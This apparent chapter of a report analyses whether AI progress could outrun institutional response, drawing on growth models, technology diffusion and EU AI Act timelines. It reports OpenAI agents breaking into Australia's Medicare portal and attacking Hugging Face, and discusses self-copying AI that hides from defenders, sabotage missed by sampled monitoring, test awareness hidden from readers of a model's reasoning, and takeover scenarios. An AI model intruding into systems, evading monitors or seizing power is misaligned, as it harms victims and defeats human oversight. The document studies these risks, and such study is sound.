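Today's economy grows far more slowly, partly because there would be nobody to staff new factories. Americans therefore consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. Binder finds that even a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips would not slow growth much. A $30,000 robot that worked around the clock in place of a $30-an-hour worker would pay for itself in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks.

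The first doubling would be slower, because the world has few capable robots and too few machine tools to make them quickly. In Binder's model of the transition, overall production takes several years to double, and electricity generation doubles in about four years and again in another two. At first, prices of physical goods might rise as investors competed for machinery, and more people might work in factories.

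Binder considers several possible limits on growth. Mining makes up only about 1 per cent of output, so more expensive minerals would not slow growth much. Cheap oil would run out after output had grown severalfold, but other energy sources could replace it. Regulation could slow construction, though he expects construction to move to states or countries that allow it.

He is less convincing about work that robots cannot do. If people still had to do one task in 20, he argues, the workers freed from the other 19 could move to it, and production could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. At one doubling a year, that would take a little over four years, and he expects AI to have learned the remaining tasks by then. But if people still had to do one task in five, production could grow only fivefold, and AI would have a little over two years to learn the rest. The calculation also assumes that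 the freed workers could do the remaining tasks, which might require scarce skills.

Energy eventually sets a firmer limit. People currently use roughly one six-thousandth as much energy as the Earth absorbs from sunlight. If energy use doubled every year, it would reach that amount in about 13 years. Annual doubling could therefore transform the world economy but could not continue on Earth for long.

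For the speed argument, the slow start matters as much as the later doubling time. A rush to build power stations and robot factories would be visible from the beginning, and on Binder's figures governments would have several years before output first doubled. Countries that started late would still fall far behind. Binder notes that once output doubles every year, a country two years ahead produces four times as much as its rival, including weapons.

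### Hanson's growth modes

The economist Robin Hanson uses history to argue that growth could become faster still. In *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, published on Overcoming Bias, he divides the human past into three periods of roughly steady exponential growth, which he calls growth modes. The growth of animal brains, which preceded them, was much slower.

| Mode | Doubling time | Speed compared with the mode before |
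|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 30 million years | – |
| Foraging | 250,000 years | 120 times |
| Farming | 1,000 years | 250 times |
| Industry | 15 years | about 67 times |

Another jump in the same range, with growth speeding up by a factor of 67 to 250, would cut the doubling time to between three weeks and three months. Each earlier transition between human growth modes took less than one doubling time of the mode it replaced. If that happened again, the transition would take less than 15 years.

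Three jumps are a small sample, and the oldest figures are necessarily rough. The growth of brains also differs in kind from the growth of an economy. The pattern can show that another large increase in the growth rate would have precedents, but it gives little reason to expect one at any particular time.

Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016) describes one way it might happen. Its "ems" are computer emulations of individual human brains, detailed enough to think and work as the originals did. Once a few ems existed, their owners could make any number of copies, and Hanson estimates that the economy might then double about every month. This growth wouldn't require any em to be smarter than the best human workers. Hanson expects it to be spread across the whole economy, and he argues against a sudden takeoff led by a single system.

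An em economy that doubled every month would have to double its supply of computers, electricity and cooling every month too. Monthly doubling is about 12 times as fast as Binder's estimate, which assumes 2017 production methods. Binder says that methods designed for robots would speed growth up. Whether they could make it 12 times as fast is an engineering question that we cannot answer from historical growth rates.

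### Competition between fast copiers

When workers can multiply this fast, their wages can fall to the cost of keeping them running. In the invented example above, copies keep multiplying until competition cuts a job's monthly income to $2,000. A person who needed more than that to live could no longer compete for the work. Hanson expects most ems to earn little more than the cost of their hardware, even while the economy grows extremely fast.

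In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021), Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom consider how political institutions would be affected by digital minds that have interests of their own and might deserve rights. Such minds could multiply far faster than people, so rules that give every individual an equal share would become unstable. A guaranteed income for each citizen could become unaffordable if one citizen could turn into a million, and equal votes would let a faction win elections by copying its members. A society that wanted to keep such rules would have to limit reproduction, or change how it counted votes and shared out income. Either change would be hard to agree on in the time a digital population takes to double.

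Fast reproduction could also change what AI systems are like. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that evolution can happen without living things, as long as individuals vary, pass traits to the next generation, and differ in how successfully they spread. He expects AI systems to meet all three conditions, and he expects competition between companies and between armies to favour systems that deceive people, gain influence and are difficult to switch off.

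The population model shows how quickly this could work. Suppose two kinds of copy each multiply by 50 per cent a month. Defenders remove 30 per cent of the ordinary kind each month but only 10 per cent of a rarer kind that is better at hiding, so the ordinary kind grows by 20 per cent a month and the rare kind by 40 per cent. If the rare kind starts as 1 per cent of the population, it makes up half after about two and a half years, without anyone having designed that result.

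Natural selection requires copies that differ, and digital copying normally produces identical ones. Living things vary partly because copying their genes introduces errors, but a faulty copy of a model file is more likely to be useless than better at hiding. Useful variation would have to come from people or AI systems that retrained the models or changed their instructions. People already do this on a large scale, but they also influence which versions spread.

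The main objection to Hendrycks is that developers decide which models to train, test and sell, so AI systems may develop more like domesticated animals than wild ones. Breeders made cattle and dogs tamer than their ancestors, and developers could likewise favour systems that are honest and accept correction.

The objection is largely right about the AI systems that companies run today. Hendrycks answers that competition narrows developers' choice, because a company that insists on a safer but less effective system may lose customers to one that does not. That depends on what customers want, and most of them have good reason to avoid an AI system that deceives them. But they can choose only by what they can observe. If a system that merely appears honest is cheaper or more effective than an honest one, customers will favour it until somebody discovers the deception.

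The objection is much weaker for autonomous replication. Once software copied itself outside its developer's control, the developer would no longer choose which versions survived. Defenders would influence this by removing the copies they found, and the copies they missed would produce the next generation.

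## How fast people and institutions adapt

A team of defenders might defeat software that copies itself if it started in the fifth month but lose if it started in the seventh. How soon people can act depends on what they have to change first. An agency can take a website offline within days of learning about a fault, but a profession may need a generation to change how it works.

Biological change is the slowest kind of adaptation. If carriers of a gene variant had 5 per cent more surviving children than other people, the variant would need about 94 generations to spread from 1 per cent of the population to half, or some 2,600 years at 28 years a generation. Evolution could therefore do almost nothing to help people adapt to AI, even if a takeoff lasted for centuries.

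Education and careers change over decades. If people work for 40 years and a school reform reaches only new workers, they will make up half the workforce after 20 years. Professions can retrain existing members, but new knowledge still spreads slowly. In 2011 Morris, Wooding and Grant reviewed studies of how long medical research takes to reach patients, and found that the estimates clustered around 17 years. The studies used different starting and finishing points, so this is only a rough guide.

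Firms, legislatures and emergency services can move faster than that, though their speed varies enormously from case to case.

### Why adaptation lags

In *Social Change* (1922), the American sociologist William Ogburn introduced the term "cultural lag" for the delay between a change in technology and the changes it requires in law, custom and organisation. One of his main examples was workplace injury. An injured American worker usually had to sue and prove that the employer was at fault, a rule that suited small workshops better than factories full of dangerous machines. Factory accidents were common by about 1870, but states did not begin to pass lasting compensation laws until around 1910.

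Ogburn expected lags to pile up because technology keeps accelerating, as each invention gives inventors more to combine. To support the idea that inventions grow out of existing knowledge, he and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently.

The list is good evidence about how inventions arise, but it does not help measure lags. Dating the start of a lag requires deciding when the old rules stopped being good enough, which is partly a political judgement. Germany set up compulsory accident insurance in 1884, a generation before most American states did, although its factories used similar machines. Much of the American delay must therefore have come from politics and law rather than the speed of technical change.

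David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a different difficulty, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it cheaply but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, industry and daily life depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive.

Collingridge argued from case studies, including one of lead in petrol. American companies began selling leaded petrol in 1923, and refineries and car makers built their products around it. Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021. Some doctors warned about lead poisoning from the start, so ignorance explains only part of the delay. The case fits the second half of Collingridge's dilemma, that established technologies are hard to change, better than the first, that the harms of new ones are hard to foresee.

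The legal scholar Gary Marchant applied the argument to legislation in a 2011 book on what he and his co-editors called the "pacing problem". He argued that the gap between technology and law was growing because technology was accelerating while legislatures, regulators and courts were slowing down. His evidence consists mainly of examples from American law.

A common example of law falling behind technology is an American privacy law of 1986, which let police read e-mails more than 180 days old without a warrant. Storage was expensive at the time, so it seemed reasonable to treat a message that old as abandoned. Within twenty years people were keeping their e-mail indefinitely. When a federal appeals court ruled in 2010 that police needed a warrant, Congress had still not changed the law.

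Examples like this one can exaggerate the problem, because people notice the laws that fit new technology badly and overlook the ones that fit well. Laws against fraud and negligence apply to a new product on the day it goes on sale. When an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website in 2026, the country already had a law against computer intrusion, as ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* points out. The government still had to work out whether that law covered an intrusion no person had ordered.

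### How long technologies take to spread

Ogburn, Collingridge and Marchant all relied on selected cases. Economists have measured how long technologies take to come into use, a narrower question, across many technologies and countries. Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention.

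Often nobody recorded when a country first used a technology, so the economists inferred the date from how its use grew afterwards. In their model, use rises steeply at first because each improved version adds a lot to the few already in use. Later versions add proportionally less, so the curve flattens. A curve that is still bending sharply therefore indicates that the country started recently.

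In Comin and Hobijn's working version of the paper (2008), this method gave precise and plausible dates for about two-thirds of the 1,278 combinations of country and technology with enough data. The average lag there was 47 years, with a standard deviation of 39, so the average is a poor forecast for any single technology. Differences between technologies accounted for 54 per cent of the variation, and differences between countries for 18 per cent.

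Newer technologies spread faster. A 2018 post on the blog Marginal Revolution, *If technology has arrived everywhere, why has income diverged?*, reports mean adoption lags of 130 years for spindles and 110 years for ships, which the underlying study dates to 1779 and 1788. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026) extended that study's method to 31 technologies, including recent digital ones, and found that average lags fell from 50 years for technologies from before 1950 to 15 years for those from after 2000.

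The drop to 15 years is probably overstated. A technology invented in 2005 cannot yet show a lag of thirty years, so countries that will adopt it late are missing from the average. But Comin and Hobijn found that adoption sped up throughout the two centuries, so recent data alone cannot explain the trend. *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, an earlier paper by Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, found that gaps between countries in the use of a typical technology closed by about 4 per cent a year, which would halve them in about 17 years. The gaps closed three times as fast for technologies developed since 1925 as for older ones.

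A technology also takes time to spread within a country after its first use there. In Fink and colleagues' data, Vietnam did not reach the 1980 US level of personal computer use until 1994. Across all 31 technologies, developing economies use what they have adopted about half as intensively as advanced economies do.

These worldwide averages include many countries that adopted technologies late because they were poor, but the companies building advanced AI are in some of the richest countries. A single country's factories give a better idea of how long organisations take to change once a technology is available.

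American factories probably first used electricity to drive machines in 1883 (Devine 1983, *From Shafts to Wires*). The economic historian Paul David found in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) that electric motors still supplied less than 5 per cent of factories' mechanical drive in 1899 and took about two more decades to reach half. By 1929 they supplied about 78 per cent.

At first, factory owners replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor. It turned the same long shafts under the ceiling, and belts still carried the power down to the machines. According to Devine, the whole network had to turn all day even when few machines were in use, and one broken shaft could stop an entire room. Factories then began to drive small groups of machines with separate motors, and eventually gave each machine its own.

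Once each machine had its own motor, factories no longer had to line machines up under a shaft. They could arrange them in the order of the work, in lighter, single-storey buildings, and change one department without stopping the others. But this often required a new factory, and David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, conclude that replacing an old one that still worked was rarely profitable. The price of electricity from power stations also didn't fall substantially until after about 1914.

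The benefits were slow to appear but then grew quickly. For about three decades, manufacturing output had grown less than 1 per cent a year faster than the labour and capital going into it. Between 1919 and 1929 the difference was more than 5 per cent a year, and growth accelerated in 13 of 14 major industry groups. David and Wright attribute this partly to electricity, but also to a sharp fall in immigration and to higher wages, which gave firms a reason to use workers more efficiently.

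Noahpinion draws a more hopeful lesson from electrification, arguing that once a technology is useful enough to be worth adopting, each place that adopts it gets the full gains quickly. The national average could still rise slowly, because thousands of factories reached that point at different times, even if a new factory could gain a great deal within a few years of opening.

AI is easier to adopt than an electric motor because a firm can start using it without a new building. The US Census Bureau has asked firms about AI every two weeks since September 2023, when 3.7 per cent said they used it to produce goods or services. By the middle of 2025 the figure was about 9 per cent. The bureau then widened the question to cover any business function. This change raised the figure immediately, so the two series are not comparable. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reported in August 2026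 that the share on the wider question rose from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months.

A simple projection shows what that pace would mean. Economists often describe the spread of a technology with a logistic curve, which is S-shaped:

share of firms = ceiling / (1 + e^−(a + bt))

Here t is time, b is the speed of adoption and a sets the position of the curve. If every firm eventually adopts AI, a rise from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months puts b at about 0.38 a year. Half of firms would then be using AI about three and a half years after the second figure, and nine-tenths after about nine years. Two points are a weak basis for a forecast, and firms may speed up as AI improves. The survey also counts a firm that uses AI for one small task the same as one that has reorganised around it.

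Some authors expect slow diffusion of this kind to protect society from sudden change. However, the measurements cover use by customers, and a developer can run a new model in its own data centres long before any customer adopts it.

### The dates of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is the most ambitious attempt so far to regulate AI by law. It places its strictest general duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applicants or act as safety parts in machinery.

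| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 21 April 2021 | The European Commission proposes the Act |
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| December 2023 | Negotiators for the Parliament and member states agree on the main terms |
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on a few uses start to apply |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models start to apply |
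| 19 November 2025 | The Commission proposes to postpone the high-risk duties |
| 27 July 2026 | The postponement enters into force |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties start for uses such as hiring (originally 2 August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties start for AI in regulated products (originally 2 August 2027) |

The Act took three years and three months to go from proposal to law. If there is no further delay, the first high-risk duties will apply six years and seven months after the proposal, and the last more than seven years after it.

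ChatGPT was released while EU legislators were still negotiating the AI Act. The Commission's proposal had no specific rules for general-purpose models like the one behind ChatGPT, so Parliament and the member states had to add them. Those rules began to apply 32 months after ChatGPT's release. That is quick for a law covering 27 countries, and it was possible only because a suitable bill was already under discussion.

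The legislators deliberately included two or three of the seven years to give companies time to prepare, since a duty that nobody knows how to meet achieves little. The Commission's main reason for the postponement was that the technical standards companies needed were not ready. The specialist committees responsible for them had missed the date set by the law.

The postponement took about eight months to pass and entered into force six days before the first high-risk duties were due. European institutions can therefore legislate several times as fast as they did for the original Act when the change is narrow and a deadline is close. Postponing duties is also easier than agreeing on new ones.

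Even eight months would be a long time in the fastest takeoffs. Forethought expects AI research effort to grow at least 25-fold a year once it matches human effort. At that rate, it would grow about ninefold in the eight months it takes to pass a law as simple as the postponement, and nearly 40,000-fold in the time the original Act took to become law.

### Three fast responses

Governments and companies have sometimes moved much faster. Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the Covid-19 virus on 11 January 2020, and Britain authorised the vaccine from Pfizer and BioNTech on 2 December, 326 days later. The fastest vaccine development before that, for mumps in the 1960s, took about four years.

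Researchers had done much of the work on Covid-19 vaccines before the virus appeared. They had spent decades learning to make vaccines from messenger RNA, a molecule that carries instructions for making proteins. They had also learned from related coronaviruses which viral protein to target and how to keep it in the right shape. Moderna and American government scientists settled on a design within two days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence. Most of the remaining time went on trials in people, which better or faster thinking could have shortened only a little. Governments paid companies to build up production before the results were in, and regulators already had the power to authorise medicines in an emergency. The response broke records for speed, but it still came after about 1.5 million reported deaths.

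The 2008 bank rescues took days or weeks. The investment bank Lehman Brothers failed on 15 September. The next day the Federal Reserve, America's central bank, agreed to lend $85 billion to the insurer AIG, using an emergency power that dated from 1932. Congress rejected a rescue bill on 29 September, then passed a revised one worth $700 billion on 3 October. Eleven days later the Treasury announced it would invest up to $250 billion of that money directly in banks.

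Here too, officials had a plan to work from. Two of them had written "Break the Glass" in April 2008, setting out ways to rescue the banks if the crisis got worse. But the mortgage market had been in visible trouble since 2007, and the government had not prevented the collapse. The rescue stopped the panic in weeks, but Congress took until July 2010 to pass the main law meant to prevent another collapse, and regulators then spent years writing the detailed rules.

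The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, is a slower success. The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned in 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons, gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, could damage the layer. British scientists reported a large seasonal hole over Antarctica in May 1985. Governments signed the treaty 28 months later, and it came into force in January 1989.

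The response to ozone depletion took 13 years from the first warning. Treaty negotiations moved quickly after 1985 because governments had signed a framework agreement on ozone two months before scientists reported the hole, and because a few companies made most of the chemicals. The treaty also let governments tighten limits on chemicals it already covered without ratifying a new treaty. They did this repeatedly as the evidence improved, so the response continued to speed up after the first agreement.

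In all three cases, people had already done research or planning, could see and measure the threat, and had an institution with money or legal authority to act. Their task was also fairly well defined, because officials knew what a successful vaccine trial or a solvent bank would look like.

A clear threat and heavy spending do not guarantee a fast response. When scientists identified the virus that causes AIDS in 1984, the American health secretary hoped to have a vaccine ready for testing in about two years. Governments have since spent billions of dollars, but more than forty years later there is still no effective vaccine, because HIV changes too fast and hides too well for the methods that worked against Covid-19. Judging emergency response by its famous successes therefore makes it look more dependable than it is.

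With AI, the hardest of these conditions to meet may be that the threat is visible. A bank failure is public within hours and a new disease fills hospitals, but an AI system can do something dangerous inside a company or on somebody else's server without anyone noticing.

### Response times in 2026

The breach of Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system, shows how long such an incident can go unnoticed. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs it from almost 100 pages of official messages. An internal OpenAI agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of public models, was researching medical spending as part of a test. Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, it got into a Medicare statistics portal and retrieved non-public data.

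| Stage | Time taken |
|---|---|
| From the breach to OpenAI's internal record of it (by 12 August) | up to 54 days |
| From that record to OpenAI's e-mail to the government (10 September) | at least 29 days |
| From the e-mail to the first time staff read it (11 September) | about 36 hours |
| From the first reading to taking the portal offline (15 September) | about 4 days |

The agent had needed about an hour, while the whole response took 88 days. The government knew nothing for the first 83 days. Officials took the portal offline less than six days after the e-mail arrived, although people often assume that governments are the slow part of a response to AI.

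OpenAI could have shortened the first delay only by looking sooner. Its staff found the breach in a retrospective review of what Information Age describes as "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports that OpenAI agreed at a parliamentary inquiry that the breach might not have come to light without the review. OpenAI might then never have responded to it.

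The second delay, between discovery and notification, was OpenAI's choice. ITPro reports that the company attributed it to "validating and investigating the facts". Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, later apologised to the inquiry and said the company had learned that it was better to inform people "even with partial information" (The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026)).

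Some of the government's delay came from ordinary office routine. OpenAI wrote to an address for tip-offs from the public, which staff checked once a day. They opened the message on a Friday afternoon and began checking it on the Monday. They rated the incident low-impact, and the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about it only on 19 September, nine days after the e-mail. When a ministerial adviser asked whether anyone had involved the institute, the agency's security chief answered that staff had first worked on verifying and containing the problem.

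That was a sensible order for a minor breach. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records, so the long delay probably did little direct harm. A more damaging incident would have alarmed officials sooner once they knew about it, but it might not have been easier to detect.

The attack on Hugging Face went through the same stages much faster. It lasted from 11 to 13 July, according to OpenAI's technical report and Fortune. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out. That was nine days after the attack began, compared with up to 54 days for the Medicare breach. OpenAI and two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, published their investigations on 26 August.

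One likely reason for the difference is that Hugging Face, the victim, had noticed the attack and made it public, which gave OpenAI something specific to look for. The attack was also much larger, involving hundreds of agents. Two cases are too few to establish a typical response time. People study only the incidents they eventually find, so the true average is probably longer than the average for known cases.

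The Medicare breach came 22 days before the attack on Hugging Face, but OpenAI found it only in the review that followed the attack. If the company had detected the breach within three weeks, it would have known that one of its agents had broken into an outside system before hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face.

After the breach, OpenAI changed its procedures faster than the Australian government could change the law. Kwon told the inquiry that by 6 October, less than four weeks after the e-mail, OpenAI had introduced immediate notification and regular updates for affected organisations. He said it was also reviewing agents' tests going back to November 2025 and planned to monitor new models more closely during training. The government set up a taskforce and a rapid review, but it doesn't expect to introduce AI safety legislation until 2027.

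Sarma and colleagues warn that annual government assessments will be too slow if AI that can transform society arrives in the late 2020s. The Medicare breach, the attack on Hugging Face and the response to both all happened between June and October 2026, too quickly for regular assessments to have been much help.

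## Why a gap between the two rates would be dangerous

The response to the Medicare breach took 88 days, and the EU AI Act took about 40 months to go from proposal to law. How far AI moves in such a period depends on how fast it is improving. If a capability has a doubling time d, then over a response lag L it grows by a factor of:

2^(L/d)

In March 2025 Forethought reported that the length of machine-learning tasks leading models could complete was doubling roughly every seven months. At that rate, it would grow about 50-fold in forty months (5.7 doublings). If it doubled every four months instead, it would grow about 1,000-fold in the same period (ten doublings). Lermen (2026), in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, calculates that effective compute, an input to AI that combines hardware with gains from better algorithms, already doubles about every 3.7 months.

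The table applies the formula to four responses from 2020 to 2026. The last column is a hypothetical fast takeoff.

| Response | Lag | Growth if doubling takes 7 months | 4 months | 1 month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare breach, from intrusion to taking the portal offline | 2.9 months | 1.3-fold | 1.7-fold | 7-fold |
| Postponing the AI Act's high-risk duties | 8 months | 2.2-fold | 4-fold | 256-fold |
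| Covid-19 vaccine, from genetic sequence to authorisation | 10.7 months | 2.9-fold | 6.4-fold | about 1,700-fold |
| AI Act, from proposal to law | 40 months | about 50-fold | about 1,000-fold | about a trillionfold |

Some limit would stop the growth long before it reached a factor of a trillion, so legislators who began work at the start of such a takeoff would finish after it was over.

How much a capability grows before society responds depends only on the ratio of the response time, L, to the capability's doubling time, d. If the EU had passed the Act in 20 months, a capability that doubled every four months would have grown 32-fold in that time. The growth would have been the same if the Act had taken 40 months and the capability had doubled every eight.

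None of these figures measures danger. A model whose time horizon grows from one hour to 50 can do tasks that take a skilled person more than a working week, but it hasn't become 50 times as harmful. Suppose a cyberattack would take an expert 200 hours. Growth from one hour to 50 adds little to the risk of that attack, and the fourfold rise from 50 to 200 adds most of it. The risk also depends on who can use the model, whether it refuses harmful requests, and how well its targets are defended. Ord warns that a time horizon could rise to infinity without other measures of intelligence doing the same.

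A growing gap can also be harmless for a while. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines the gap as AI capability minus the capacity to control it, and points out that growth in the gap does not prove that control has failed or ever will. Suppose both could be measured on one scale, where safeguards are adequate up to level 100 and AI is at level 40. If the safeguards improve by 1 point a month and AI by 3, AI catches up after 30 months. If AI improves by 13 points a month, it catches up after 5. AI improves faster than the safeguards in both cases, but in the slower one people have six times as long to respond.

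### A century in a decade

In Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse ask what would have happened if all the discoveries and inventions of 1925–2025 had come in the ten years after 1925. Physicists would have discovered nuclear fission in mid-1926 and tested an atomic bomb about 200 days later. Astronauts would have walked on the Moon in 1929. If political events had sped up too, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, believed that having only 24 hours to make the real decision would have led to a course "quite different and filled with far more risks".

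If everything sped up equally, including human thought, history would take the same course in less time. But MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that technology would speed up much more than deliberation. They compare this to a century in which technology advanced at its usual pace but everybody was awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day. Institutions also have fixed schedules. If technology moved ten times as fast, a parliament elected for four years would see 40 years of technical change before the next election. AI advisers might help its members a great deal, but the members would still have to understand the advice, decide whether to trust it and agree with one another.

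MacAskill and Moorhouse think this acceleration is more likely than not if companies keep scaling up AI. They estimate that a century of progress in a decade would take roughly a 1,000-fold increase in research effort. They raise this to 10,000-fold because extra thinking cannot fully replace experiments and equipment. In their conservative case, the compute used for training stops growing when AI research effort matches human effort, but AI research effort still grows fivefold a year after that, or about ten-million-fold in a decade.

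That leaves a wide margin, but the comparison with the twentieth century is less certain than the arithmetic. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that medicine or particle physics might lag, but argue that very fast progress in mathematics, computing and simulation could make up for it. Yet most of the alarming events in their thought experiment depend on physical technology. The Manhattan Project had to build enormous plants to produce its uranium and plutonium, and faster thinking alone would not have built them ten times as fast. If a decade brought a century's worth of progress in mathematics but not in weapons, it might be much easier to live through.

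Their point about deliberation doesn't depend on a tenfold acceleration. If technology moved only three times as fast and institutions did not change, technology would change as much in the 40 months it took to make a law as it used to in ten years.

### Fewer lessons from weaker systems

People usually learn to manage a technology from failures that are small enough to survive. Ord argues that bigger jumps between AI models would leave society less able to learn this way, because it would never experience the ill effects of the systems in between. Suppose a company releases a model every six months. If capability doubles once a year, each model is about 1.4 times as capable as the last, and the faults of one are a fair guide to the faults of the next. If capability doubles every month, each model is 64 times as capable as the last. The company could release models more often, but people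 would still have only six months to adapt to a 64-fold change.

When AI systems do the research, a fault can also pass from one generation to the next. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) warns that a misaligned system, one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, could "poison" the development of its successors. It adds that as people take less part in the research, they could lose the opportunity and the expertise to find such faults. A developer that noticed the problem three generations later could not fix it by reverting to the previous version.

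Slow progress helps people learn from an incident only if someone notices it. OpenAI could not learn from the Medicare breach before the attack on Hugging Face, because it had not yet noticed the breach.

### More research than people can check

Lermen estimates how much AI output people would have to monitor. A leading model on current hardware can produce about 1,000 tokens a second, so 10,000 agents would produce nearly a trillion a day. A thousand people, each reading 250 words a minute for 40 hours a week, would average about 86 million words a day, or roughly one ten-thousandth of that output. If the number of agents grows about 3.3-fold a year, in line with the world's AI hardware, the share those people could read would fall to about a millionth by 2030.

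A typical agent probably writes more slowly than 1,000 tokens a second. But even at 10 tokens a second, the 30,000 agents that Anthropic ran at once in August 2026 would write about 300 times as much as the thousand people could read.

Managers don't read every thought of their human researchers either. They look at results and check a sample. Sampling works well for common faults but badly for rare ones. If one passage in a thousand shows an agent cheating, people who read 10,000 random passages will find about ten examples. But if a single passage contains the only sign of sabotage, and people read one ten-thousandth of the output, they will almost certainly miss it.

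Lermen doubts that it would be enough to have other AI systems read everything and pass on what looks suspicious. This would require a trustworthy AI overseer, which safety researchers do not yet know how to build, and people tend to stop double-checking once the first few rounds come out clean. The overseer may also lack the information it needs. When Anthropic tested its Mythos model, the model wrote in about 1 per cent of transcripts that it might be in a test, while measurements of its internal activity detected such awareness in 29 per cent. An overseer that read only the written reasoning would have missed most of those cases.

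Lermen also expects automation to speed up work on capabilities more than work on safety. A program either passes its tests or fails, so AI systems can practise on such tasks thousands of times. Nobody has a comparable score for honesty, or an agreed definition of what it means for a system to accept correction. However, automation already works in the part of safety research that does have clear measures. Chan and colleagues cite a case in which AI systems working on their own found better solutions to a safety research problem than human experts had. The imbalance is therefore likely to be worst in the conceptual parts of safety research, where people can't easily tell whether a persuasive answer is correct.

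### Attacks before defences

AI would help defenders as well as attackers, so faster progress would not necessarily favour either. Chan and colleagues think that in mostly digital fields such as computer security, attack and defence might both move at the speed of AI. In other fields, defence often depends more on slow physical work than attack does. AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and give it to one person at a time.

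Putting a solution into use can take far longer than designing it. Scientists designed one Covid-19 vaccine in two days, but Britain did not authorise any until day 326, so instant design would have saved almost none of that time. Even in computer security, where AI can speed up defence as well as attack, an AI system may write a fix in minutes, but the hospital that needs it may take weeks to install it.

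The order of discoveries matters too. If models able to help with biological weapons arrive before good safeguards against misuse, the period in between will be dangerous, even if the safeguards are eventually excellent. A faster pace could shorten that period but could also make the models used during it far more capable.

Some defences avoid the lag because people can put them in place before they know what the threat is. Forethought suggests stockpiling protective equipment and installing germ-killing ultraviolet lamps indoors, which would work against a virus nobody had yet identified. A general defence is harder to find against swarms of small armed drones, which Forethought says are currently much cheaper to build than to stop.

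### Leads that become decisive

The lag formula also applies to rivals. Suppose one country's AI is three months behind another's. If capability doubles once a year, the leader is about 1.2 times as capable, and the difference may hardly matter. If it doubles every month, the same three months make the leader eight times as capable. That ratio stays constant if the doubling time does, but if the doubling time keeps shrinking, the leader pulls further ahead even when its rival makes the same progress three months later.

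A lead in AI becomes a lead in power only when the leader turns it into weapons, wealth or influence. An army with AI eight times as capable still needs equipment, and a nuclear-armed rival can retaliate even if its software is far behind. But Forethought points out that a state with truly effective missile defence could strike first without fear of retaliation, and that rivals might attack before the defence was ready. Chan and colleagues similarly argue that the mere prospect of a decisive lead in AI could give rivals a reason to threaten or take pre-emptive action, so the harm might come before anyone had the lead.

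The same could happen inside a country. A leader who wants to seize power today needs soldiers and officials to cooperate, and they can refuse. If AI systems did those jobs and followed orders, far fewer people could stop a takeover. Courts and legislatures could still object, but only after it was complete.

Rivals might also catch up quickly by copying methods or stealing models, which would help preserve the balance of power. Chan and colleagues add that a lead in a field where defence is easier than attack could make conflict less likely. A three-month lead is therefore most dangerous in a field such as hacking, where the leader can act on it at once and from a distance.

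### Speed as a cause and speed as an obstacle

Speed itself can create the danger, or a large part of it, even if every AI system does exactly what its operator wants. A race for a decisive lead could start a war, and AI that sped up the design of viruses more than the production of vaccines could kill people.

In the cases of lost lessons and unchecked research, the harm comes from a fault in the AI, and speed removes the chance to find and repair it. An AI researcher that worked too fast to be checked would do no damage if it were perfectly reliable, while an unreliable one could do damage at any speed but would be easier to catch if it worked slowly.

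*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* calls recursive self-improvement a possible "risk amplifier" and says that acceleration is neither necessary nor sufficient for an existential catastrophe. Several writers go further and argue that concern about speed distracts from the main problem.

### Fatal at any speed

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute think the level of capability AI reaches matters most. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that nobody knows how to give a superintelligence goals that people would endorse, and that almost any other goal would give it reason to gather power and remove whatever might switch it off. In their view, a superintelligence with the wrong goals would kill everyone, so its developers would get only one try at getting those goals right.

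In *More Was Possible*, a review of the book, Clara Collier objects that this argument implicitly depends on an intelligence explosion. If progress is continuous, she says, people will have more than one try. Max Harms replies in *Contra Collier on IABIED* that in the book's own catastrophe scenario, AI systems cannot improve themselves much until people have already lost control. He compares the situation to an asteroid heading for Earth, which engineers would have only one chance to deflect even though they have learned a great deal from earlier space missions.

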